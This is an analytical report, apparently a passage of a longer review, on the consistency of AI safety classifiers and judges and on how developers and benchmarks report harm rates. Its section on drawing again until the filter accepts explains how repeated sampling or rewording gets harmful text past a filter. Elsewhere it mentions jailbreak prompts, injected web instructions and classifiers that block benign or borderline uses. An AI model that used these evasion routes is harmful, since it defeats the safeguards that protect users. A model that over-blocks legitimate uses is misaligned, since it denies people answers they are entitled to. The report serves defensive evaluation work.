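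One added sentence can sway language models that compare outputs for safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had 11 models compare pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond. The full response still followed, so the two were equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always rated the apologetic version as safer, Command R tended to prefer the version without an apology, and Command R Plus almost always called a tie.

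These are older models, and comparing two responses draws attention to the one thing that differs. The effect was smaller when the two responses came from different language models. In that case, adding the apology to one model's responses raised that model's win rate by about 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

Some models also change their verdicts when the text stays exactly the same. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that three of their 11 models changed between 3.1% and 5.7% of their judgements on repeated runs, even at temperature 0. In Weng and colleagues' experiment with newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave different verdicts in 6.3% of pairs of identical runs, compared with 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

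A test of rewording should therefore subtract this background rate:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate on identical reruns.

Subtracting the share of verdicts that change on a simple rerun can affect which model looks worst. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts when Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, but it also changed 6.8% when they reran the same prompt. The difference was only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for Claude Haiku.

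### Training a classifier to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the six guards to give every rewording of an answer about the same score. For each set of rewordings, they chose a target score and adjusted the guard to reduce

loss = average of |score of a rewording − target|.

The method needs no human labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores. Using the mean of those scores as the target reduced flips but made the guards more lenient. Leniency can itself reduce flips, since a guard that passes everything never flips. Some guards no longer gave any confident "harmful" verdicts on the rewordings, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of human-labeled responses, fell slightly.

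The researchers therefore chose a target that follows the main group of scores and disregards outliers. Suppose five rewordings have harm scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.57, 0.55 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.48, so training towards it would make the guard pass all five at a threshold of 0.5. Because one score is far below the rest, the improved method picks a target of about 0.58, which keeps the set above the threshold. If one score is far above the rest, the method sets the target towards the lower scores instead.

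With this target, the average flip rate fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six guards. But that average weights the three score bands equally, even though flips are far rarer among low-scoring answers. Among originals that the guard passed, the flip rate rose for five of the six guards. For Llama Guard 3 8B, it rose from 0.5% to 1.6%, while the rate among flagged originals fell from 59.1% to 50.0%. If this guard flagged the same share of originals before and after training, and that share was below about 10%, its overall flip rate rose.

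Results were also mixed for styles that the guards had not seen in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Before training, Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a harm score of 0.79 and "Yo-ho-ho, don't let no one in, matey!" a score of 0.12. After training, the scores were 0.88 and 0.72. But among low-scoring answers, the flip rate on unseen styles rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger version of Granite Guardian.

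Calibration improved by 35% for the smaller Llama Guard model and 28% for the larger one, somewhat less than the paper's text claims. Calibration error rose for both Granite Guardian models, which had started with the best calibration.

A developer can lower a classifier's flip rate in a score band without changing any verdicts. Temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the middle band from 50% to 3%, even though every flip remained. The researchers used a temperature of 5, which turns a harm score of 0.02 into 0.31, so many stable, harmless answers moved into the middle band and lowered its flip rate. Flip rates by band are therefore hard to compare between classifiers that spread their scores differently.

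Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy. The smaller ShieldGemma model had the largest relative drop in its average flip rate, from 35.0% to 6.5%, but it still classified only 49% of the BeaverTails responses correctly. Training without labels can reinforce a mistake. If a guard wrongly passes 50 of the 60 door sentences, the target will follow the majority, and the guard will learn to pass the other ten as well. A developer who has a reliable label for one member of the family can use that label as the target instead.

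### Why some neighbours must get different verdicts

No amount of training can give every pair of similar outputs the same verdict. A chain of outputs can run from *x*₀, which is clearly harmless, to *xₙ*, which is clearly harmful, with only a tiny change at each step, as in the sorites series where the force of the door rises by one newton at a time. If a classifier passes *x*₀ and flags *xₙ*, it must give different verdicts to at least one pair of adjacent outputs in the chain.

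1. At least one output in the chain gets a flag, because *xₙ* does. Let *xₖ* be the earliest one that does.
2. *xₖ* is not *x*₀, because the classifier passes *x*₀. So *xₖ* has a neighbour before it, *xₖ*₋₁.
3. The classifier passes *xₖ*₋₁, because *xₖ* is the earliest output with a flag.
4. The neighbours *xₖ*₋₁ and *xₖ* therefore get different verdicts.

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it also applies to a human labeller. A better classifier can move the point where the verdict changes to a more sensible place but can't remove it. Anyone who searches such a chain will find two almost identical outputs with opposite verdicts, which is no evidence that the classifier is bad.

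Adding a third verdict, human review, makes the difference in treatment between near-identical outputs less severe. If the classifier sends the middle of the chain to review, no output that it passes needs to be next to one that it flags. Neighboring outputs still get different verdicts at two points in the chain, but in each case one of the two goes to review.

The proof does not justify different verdicts for outputs that mean exactly the same thing. If A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C, so a developer could sort all outputs into groups with the same meaning and give each group one verdict without contradiction. Similarity doesn't carry over this way. A rule that any two outputs with a similarity above 0.9 must get the same verdict becomes impossible to follow once a chain of such pairs connects a harmless output to a harmful one.

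Imperfect rewordings can create such a chain by accident. If a language model rewords "The door pressed on his fingers" 20 times, each time starting from its previous version, "pressed" may drift through "squeezed" to "crushed", even though each step looks like a fair paraphrase. A consistency test should therefore compare every rewording with the original rather than with the previous rewording.

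### Smooth scores and random verdicts

Scores don't have to jump where verdicts do. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this idea precise for decisions about people, such as which credit card to offer to whom. Their classifier gives each person a probability of each outcome, and similar people must get similar probabilities. With only two verdicts, the condition for outputs *x* and *y* is

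|P(flag *x*) − P(flag *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *d* measures how different the two are, from 0 to 1. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. In a chain of 100 steps, each with a distance of 0.01, the probability of a flag can rise smoothly from 0 to 1.

A fixed threshold can't satisfy the condition on such a chain. It flags each output with probability 0 or 1, so where the verdict changes, the probabilities for neighboring outputs differ by 1, a hundred times what the condition allows. The harm scores may still satisfy the condition, in which case the threshold alone causes the jump.

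Dwork and colleagues point out that a classifier can easily meet the condition by giving everyone the same probabilities. They therefore look for the classifier with the smallest expected loss among those that meet it.

A developer who wants smooth verdicts as well as smooth scores has to make the verdicts partly random. One way is to toss a coin for each output, weighted by its score, so that an output with a score of 0.5 is flagged half the time. This satisfies the condition, which concerns only probabilities, but two identical outputs with that score would still get different verdicts half the time.

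Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, analyse a better method, which draws one threshold at random and applies it to everything. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it separates two outputs only when it falls between their scores *s* and *t*, so

chance of different verdicts = |*s* − *t*|.

If the threshold is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, two door sentences with scores of 0.46 and 0.54 would get different verdicts only 8% of the time. But a clear injury with a score of 0.9 would get past the filter 10% of the time, which is a large loss of accuracy in exchange for consistency. If the threshold is instead drawn from between 0.45 and 0.55, clear cases always get the right verdict, but the chance of separating the two door sentences rises to 0.08/0.10, or 80%. Two sentences within that range whose scores are 0.005 apart would get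 different verdicts 5% of the time. Narrowing the range further brings the method closer to a fixed threshold.

Redrawing the threshold every morning could give the same output different verdicts on different days. Keeping the first draw permanently would avoid this, but the classifier would then have an ordinary fixed threshold, and near-identical outputs would have had similar chances of being flagged only before the draw. Choosing among a handful of thresholds doesn't fully solve the problem. Wu and colleagues consider a developer who picks at random from *N* fixed classifiers, with inputs that can vary continuously. They prove that unless each classifier gives every input the same verdict, some arbitrarily close pairs of inputs will get different verdicts with a probability of roughly 1/*N* or more.

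Randomising verdicts also helps anyone who can try again. Wu and colleagues note that a randomised classifier with a 99% chance of being right on each attempt will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects further objections to random verdicts, in the setting of equalising error rates between groups of people. Randomising wastes information the classifier already has, and it affects people who are unlucky rather than those whose cases are hardest to judge. Drawing the threshold from a narrow range largely answers the objection about luck, because chance then affects only borderline outputs. The objection about waste remains, because if the scores are calibrated, the threshold from the cost rule already has the lowest expected cost, and a random one cannot lower it. For most harm filters, human review of the borderline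 outputs is probably a better use of effort.

### Similar wording, different facts

How much consistency the Lipschitz condition requires depends on how the developer measures distance. Suppose the distance is the share of words that differ. "The door closed on his fingers" and "The door closed on his coat" differ in one word out of six, a distance of about 0.17. If a classifier flagged the first sentence with a probability of 0.9, it would have to flag the second with a probability of at least 0.73, so the condition would force it to make mistakes.

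Dwork and colleagues therefore require a measure that fits the task, and they say that justifying one is among the most challenging parts of their approach. They want the measure to be public and open to debate. For an injury policy, the measure would have to compare what happens to people in each text, which is close to what the policy itself has to define.

In this example, the policy counts a door closing on someone's fingers as an injury. The table compares "The door closed on his fingers" with four outputs.

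| Output | Wording | Facts | Verdict should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The door shut on his fingers" | nearly the same | the same | the same |
| "His fingers were in the frame when the door swung shut" | different | the same | the same |
| "The door nearly closed on his fingers" | nearly the same | different | different |
| "He shut the door and went to bed" | different | different | different |

A classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score on a test that uses only rewordings, because the verdict should stay the same in every case. Developers also need a contrast set, which is a collection of pairs in which a small edit changes the right verdict. XSTest applies this idea to requests, setting harmless questions that contain alarming words beside harmful ones, and SafeEditBench applies it to images.

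The natural measure for contrast pairs is the share in which both verdicts are right, which can be much lower than ordinary accuracy. A classifier that flags any text containing "door" and "fingers" would get every "nearly closed" pair wrong, although half of its individual verdicts on those pairs would be right. HaloGuard's first version, which largely ignored the answer and judged the prompt, failed this way on most of its paired answers.

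Consistency training makes contrast pairs more important. If the program that checks rewordings includes "The door nearly closed on his fingers" in the family, training will pull that sentence's score towards the others, and the classifier will learn to ignore the word "nearly". The flip rate would still improve, because the test would count the sentence as equivalent to the others.

Weng and colleagues built a two-sided test of this kind, but they edited the policy instead of the outputs. In one half, they reworded the policy, and three people had to agree that it still meant the same in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it allowed. In the other half, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. A judge that ignored the policy would pass the first half perfectly and fail the second.

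All five judges responded to the real change, which altered between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. At least 99% of those verdicts correctly went from "unsafe" to "safe". Harmless rewordings changed far fewer verdicts, at most about ten percentage points more than rerunning the judges on unchanged text did. These figures suggest that the judges distinguish the two kinds of edit fairly well, if imperfectly, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react about as strongly to both and can't tell them apart.

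Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front was the most disruptive harmless edit for three of the judges. In one case, an AI agent had correctly refused an illegal request, but the judge called its behaviour unsafe every time under the original policy. After the exceptions were moved, the verdict changed to "safe". The edit should have made no difference, but the new verdict was presumably right. Training this judge to keep its original verdict would have preserved the error.

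### Drawing again until the filter accepts

Inconsistency matters most when a system keeps trying. Redwood's filter discarded a rejected sentence and drew another, and many chatbots let users ask for a new answer. If every draw is a rewording of the same harmful sentence and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, then

chance that one of 20 draws passes = 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

A filter that catches 90% of the rewordings therefore offers little protection against 20 tries.

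The danger is smaller when the generator also writes harmless text, because the process stops at the first output that passes. Let *h* be the share of draws that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-flag rate. Then

share of accepted outputs that are harmful = *hm* / [*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 25% of harmless ones. If 2.4% of all outputs are harmful, which was about the share of injurious continuations from Redwood's unfiltered generator, then 0.3% of the outputs the classifier accepts are harmful. But for a prompt that leads to an injury in 99% of outputs, 93% of accepted outputs are harmful. An average over all prompts can hide this because few prompts are so violent.

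Redwood suggested that a filter could grow stricter with each rejection. A rejection is evidence about the prompt as well as the rejected continuation, so if the classifier has rejected 99 continuations of a prompt and accepts the hundredth, there is a good chance that the acceptance is a mistake.

This evidence can be strong. Suppose that one prompt in 100 is violent and leads to an injury in 99% of draws, while other prompts do so in 1%, and that the error rates are the same as before. The filter then rejects 89% of draws from a violent prompt and 26% of draws from any other. About 0.3% of the outputs it accepts on the first draw are harmful. Five rejections in a row are about 500 times as likely with a violent prompt, so they raise the odds that the prompt is violent from 1 to 99 to about 5 to 1. If the filter then accepts the sixth draw, that output has about a 40% chance of being harmful.

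To limit the risk, the developer could lower the threshold after every rejection so that a harmful draw's chance of passing halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. The total chance that a harmful draw gets through would then stay below 20%, however many tries there are. Stopping after three draws is simpler, but the total chance is then 27%. With either remedy, more of the acceptable sentences fail too, so it is harder to continue a fight scene harmlessly, and the user may get no continuation at all.

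### When a consistent classifier misses a whole family

The 88% figure assumes that the classifier's errors on different rewordings are unrelated. A perfectly consistent classifier makes the same decision about every member of a family, so trying another rewording achieves nothing. But if that decision is wrong, the classifier misses the whole family. The table compares, on families of 60 rewordings, two classifiers that both miss 10% of harmful outputs.

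| | Errors independent | Errors identical within a family |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one draw passes | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one of 20 draws from a family passes | 88% | 10% |
| Misses in a family of 60 | about 6 in nearly every family | all 60 in one family out of ten, none in the rest |

Real classifiers fall in between. If the correlation between errors within a family is 0.5, the beta-binomial, a common statistical model, gives a 31% chance that at least one of 20 draws passes.

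Consistency helps a filter that faces repeated attempts, because harmful text needs to pass only once to get through. It can be a drawback for a monitor that looks for suspicious users or faulty models, where a single flag is enough to start an investigation. A monitor that misses half of all harmful outputs will flag at least one of five harmful rewordings 97% of the time if its misses are independent, but only 50% of the time if it gives all five the same verdict.

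A flip rate can't show which threshold is best. In the door example, the classifier gives all 60 sentences the same verdict at thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45, but it misses them all at 0.55 and catches them all at 0.45. At 0.50, it might split them evenly, which gives the worst flip rate of the three but half as many misses as 0.55. A developer can also learn from split verdicts that the classifier is uncertain about door sentences, whereas 60 confident passes would attract no attention.

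If a consistent classifier passes one kind of harmful sentence, a user who discovers this can get every variation past it. Only tests on new families of similar sentences can reveal such a gap.

A second classifier can also help if it misses different families. If each of two classifiers misses 10% of families entirely, and their misses are independent, only 1% of families get past both. There is some evidence that different models fail in different places. Weng and colleagues compared the records on which each judge's verdict changed when the policy was reworded, and found less than 20% overlap between any two judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that panels of several models were less sensitive to superficial features than single models, though even the best panels were still sensitive to some. Flagging an output when either classifier flags it also adds false flags, so the developer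 may have to raise both thresholds, which reduces the gain.

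## What do developers and benchmark makers report about counting and borderline outputs?

To adjust a published harm rate to account for near-identical outputs, readers need to know how many prompts the developer used, how many outputs it sampled from each, and how closely the results for related outputs agree. Developers rarely publish all three.

### An audit of nine developer documents

In a preprint from the security company APIsec, Kaur looked for these details in nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. The documents gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials for only one result. They gave no information for any result on how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the full audit to separate work.

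Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why the missing details matter. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and found four for which a response was more harmful than a standard refusal, which is 1.2% of prompts (95% interval 0.3% to 3.1%). The four cases are a count of prompts, though, and Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, and Kaur points out that the rate per response can't be calculated from the card.

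Readers can only estimate a range for that rate, and they have to guess how Anthropic counted. If one harmful response out of five was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. If Anthropic judged the five responses by their average, prompts other than the four counted may also have produced an occasional harmful response, so the true rate could be higher.

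Kaur considers the rate per prompt less relevant to what a developer needs to know before deployment. That is true for a typical user, but someone who asks the same question five times may face a risk close to that rate. Anyone who quotes the 1.2% should therefore add that it comes from five attempts per prompt.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would fill in for each model and harm category before citing a clean result. The table shows the fields that matter most for near-identical outputs, with the entries for Claude 2.

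| Field | What the developer should report | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial unit | a prompt, a whole attack campaign or a repeat of the procedure | prompt |
| Sample size | the exact number of trials in that unit | 328 |
| Event count | the exact number of harmful cases in the same unit | 4 |
| Generations per prompt | the exact number | 5 |
| Correlation within a group | an estimate or an upper limit | missing |
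| Effective sample size | the sample size divided by the design effect | unavailable |
| Ordinary upper bound | the exact bound for independent trials | 3.1% |
| Adjusted upper bound | a bound from a model that allows for related trials | unavailable |

If an attacker sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. Counting each message as a separate trial is an easy mistake, and it would make the test look far more informative than it was.

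The template has no field for the number of prompt families or the size of the largest, even though Kaur justifies the correction by pointing out that many prompts are paraphrases or share a prompt template. The only group size the template records is the number of responses per prompt. A developer who followed it literally for Claude 2, with a correlation of 0.5, would divide 328 prompts by a design effect of 3 and get 109. For a rate per response, the calculation should start from the 1,640 responses, which gives 547.

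The fields also don't identify the grader or explain how it treats borderline outputs. Kaur notes elsewhere in the preprint that a stricter grader that also flags borderline outputs gives a higher harm rate for the same model, so two developers could fill in every field and still have results that nobody can compare.

### System cards from 2026

In a system card, a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one in September 2026. Both companies released newer models in November (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026; Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so their tests may have changed since.

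The main harmful-content test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. OpenAI built it around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. The score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's policies. In describing the test, OpenAI does not give the number of conversations or responses per conversation, or mention any grouping of similar cases.

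The description does not identify the graders either. OpenAI says only that they change over time, which is one reason it advises against comparing scores from different cards. In its 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI said that language models graded an earlier version of the test. The measure was called "not_unsafe", so a borderline response presumably counted as a success unless the grader considered it unsafe.

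A test built around earlier models' mistakes will probably contain many doubtful cases, as Redwood's search for mistakes did. It also favors a new model over the models whose mistakes it collects. OpenAI acknowledges this for its jailbreak prompts, which other AI models wrote to get past earlier GPT models, and warns that the results don't represent ordinary traffic. As a partial remedy, half of the jailbreak prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for these results but doesn't say whether they allow for similarities between prompts from the same attacker.

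OpenAI reports ambiguous requests separately. In its conversations about self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals what the user intends, but the whole conversation can. These requests are ambiguous because each message lacks context, so there is a right answer for a model that combines the messages. OpenAI also tests the model with a safeguard that supplies safety signals from other conversations. Another test measures needless refusals, using legitimate requests that are sensitive or easy to misinterpret. OpenAI describes no category in these tests for requests on which reasonable policies differ.

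The card uses different units for different attacks. In one jailbreak test, an attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots this worst-case count against *n*, so readers can compare models at the same number of attempts.

OpenAI instead averages over single queries when it measures defence against malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other outside content. The defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If queries were independent, an attacker with 100 of them would have a 98% chance of getting through at least once at the old rate and a 19% chance at the new one.

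The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the harmful-content results in words. The model gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single requests than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Its results on election integrity were also slightly lower, but within the margin of error. The summary does not specify whether that margin was calculated as if related prompts were independent, which could matter for such a small difference.

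Families of near-identical prompts matter less when a test is large and the difference between models is wide. According to *Section 8*, part of a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the standard test had 5,000 prompts per harm category. The model failed on more than 25% of harmful requests about illegal substances, while Claude Opus 4.6 failed on less than 5%. Anthropic tested in seven languages. Even if every prompt appeared in all seven and its translations always produced the same result, the 5,000 prompts would be equivalent to about 714 independent ones, and a 25% failure rate would still be accurate to within about three percentage points.

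Anthropic has also used "borderline" as a grade for outputs. It reports that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer "failed and borderline responses" than Claude Opus 4.8 on a new multi-turn election test. A borderline grade lets a developer see whether a model has moved from clear failures to doubtful answers, but only if the two counts are reported separately.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and said that its classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses. It also defined false positives as uses that a classifier is "not intended to block", so a borderline use that the company blocks on purpose may not count as one, even though the user loses a legitimate answer. A company could therefore lower its reported false-positive rate by widening what it intends to block.

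### Scoring a text under several policies at once

When OpenAI tests gpt-oss-safeguard, it counts a text as correct only if the model's verdict is right under every supplied policy.

OpenAI reports 46.3% for the larger safeguard model, 43.6% for the smaller one, 52.2% for its internal Safety Reasoner, 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b, on which the larger safeguard model is based.

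These scores are lower than the share of individual verdicts that were right, but OpenAI does not give the number of policies per text, so the scores can't be converted into that share. If errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean that about 86% of verdicts were right with five policies per text, or about 93% with ten. If errors tend to fall on the same texts, both percentages would be lower.

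This scoring method gives borderline cases a lot of influence. Suppose the door sentence is clearly harmless under four policies and borderline under a fifth that forbids describing an injury. A model that gets the four clear verdicts right but disagrees with the reference label on the fifth scores zero for that text. If the test contains 60 door sentences, one debatable labeling decision could change all 60 from right to wrong.

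OpenAI calls it especially surprising that the safeguard models did better than gpt-5-thinking, given their small size, but it does not report how many texts the test used. For the larger model's lead of 3.1 percentage points to be clearly more than chance, the test would need about 2,000 independent texts if the two models' errors were unrelated. It would need fewer if both models tended to fail on the same texts, and more if the test included groups of related texts.

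OpenAI also tested the models on two public datasets. On its own moderation dataset from 2022, it used its internal policies and adapted one to account for later changes. For ToxicChat, which contains real requests to a chatbot, it wrote a short prompt based on some of its policies. As with Qwen3Guard, a low score on either dataset may reflect only a difference in policy.

### How benchmarks test guard models

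Researchers have paid less attention to the datasets that test guard models than to the safety of language models. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) examined five guard models using datasets covering 18 languages and argued that their apparent shortcomings are partly due to the datasets.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, uses 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It does not score any outputs, so its results are weak evidence of how well the guardrail models would judge chatbot responses. The stated method drops entries without usable labels but has no step for finding near-copies.

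| Dataset | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | synthetic and human-written prompts |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | real requests, about 7% of them toxic |
| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe ones |

The headline score is the average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. Artificial Analysis deliberately gives ToxicChat only a third of the weight, even though that dataset supplies 70% of the prompts. This is similar to counting by family, with each dataset as a family. It stops the largest dataset from determining the result but doesn't correct for near-copies within a dataset.

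The average also combines datasets with very different shares of harmful prompts, and F1 depends on that share. A guard that misses 10% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones on both datasets would have an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest but 0.70 on ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis also reports the share of unsafe prompts each guard catches and the share of safe prompts it allows.

Artificial Analysis sets no common threshold. It converts each guard's answer into "safe" or "unsafe", so the scores depend partly on each guard's default setting. It advises developers to choose a guard that leans toward whichever error matters less for their product, which is the same logic as the cost rule.

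The comparison does not score borderline prompts separately. It includes Qwen3Guard, which has a "Controversial" label, but the published method does not specify whether that label counts as safe or unsafe. The 14-point gap between the guard's strict and loose modes on ToxicChat would change the average of the three datasets by almost five points.

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of guards against attacks on language models, draws on several existing collections. One contains 1,600 attack prompts that a language model generated from a set of handwritten examples, a method that easily produces families of near-identical prompts. The benchmark's harmless prompts include 1,613 ordinary task instructions. It also lists AdvBench, with 521 prompts, as a source of benign prompts, even though AdvBench consists of harmful requests. This is probably because the benchmark tests for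 attempts to trick a model, and AdvBench's requests are direct.

The same family of near-identical requests can affect opposite error rates in different benchmarks. If a guard flags every AdvBench request for help with hacking, those flags count as correct in a test for harmful requests but as false alarms in a test for attacks. Near-copies magnify the effect in both tests.

The *HarmBench* benchmark (2024) includes a grading prompt that tells GPT-4 to answer "Yes" or "No", with an explanation, and gives it no option for unclear cases. An output that is harmful but does not carry out the requested behaviour gets a "No". This rule is suitable for measuring whether an attack achieved its goal, but not for testing a harm classifier, because a classifier that correctly flagged such an output would appear to be wrong.

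### Repeated requests in AdvBench and HarmBench

*Intent Laundering* reports near-copies in both AdvBench and HarmBench, with far more in AdvBench. At a similarity cut-off of 0.85, 16% of HarmBench's requests had a near-copy, compared with 3.5% in an equal-sized sample of school mathematics problems.

*Intent Laundering* suggests that at least 85% of the entries in a well-designed dataset should be unique. HarmBench reaches this level at a similarity cut-off of 0.9, but AdvBench reaches it only at 0.99, where almost all the entries counted as duplicates are exact copies. The 85% target is a judgement, and it would be wrong for a test of consistency, which needs several wordings of each request.

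The paper also argues that one response is enough to test a model on a whole group of near-copies, because they all express the same harmful intention. That claim is too strong, because rewording a text often changes a guard model's verdict, and a language model may also refuse one wording and answer another.

These repetitions can spread, because researchers have used AdvBench and HarmBench as starting material for other datasets, including StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench.

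Kaur found that AdvBench and HarmBench also overlap with each other. Prompts within these benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled real chatbot requests, and Kaur says the two cover a narrow and partly redundant range of harmful prompts. Clean results on both are therefore weaker evidence than clean results on two independent benchmarks would be. Kaur used ordinary requests for the comparison, so it does not show how closely either benchmark resembles real attacks.

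Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful output on AdvBench's 520 prompts, its harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, provided the prompts are independent. If the prompts formed 130 families of four, and the model always failed on all four members of a family or on none, the limit would be 2.3%. The right figure between these limits can't be found by counting duplicates, because it depends on how often the model fails on one near-copy but not another.
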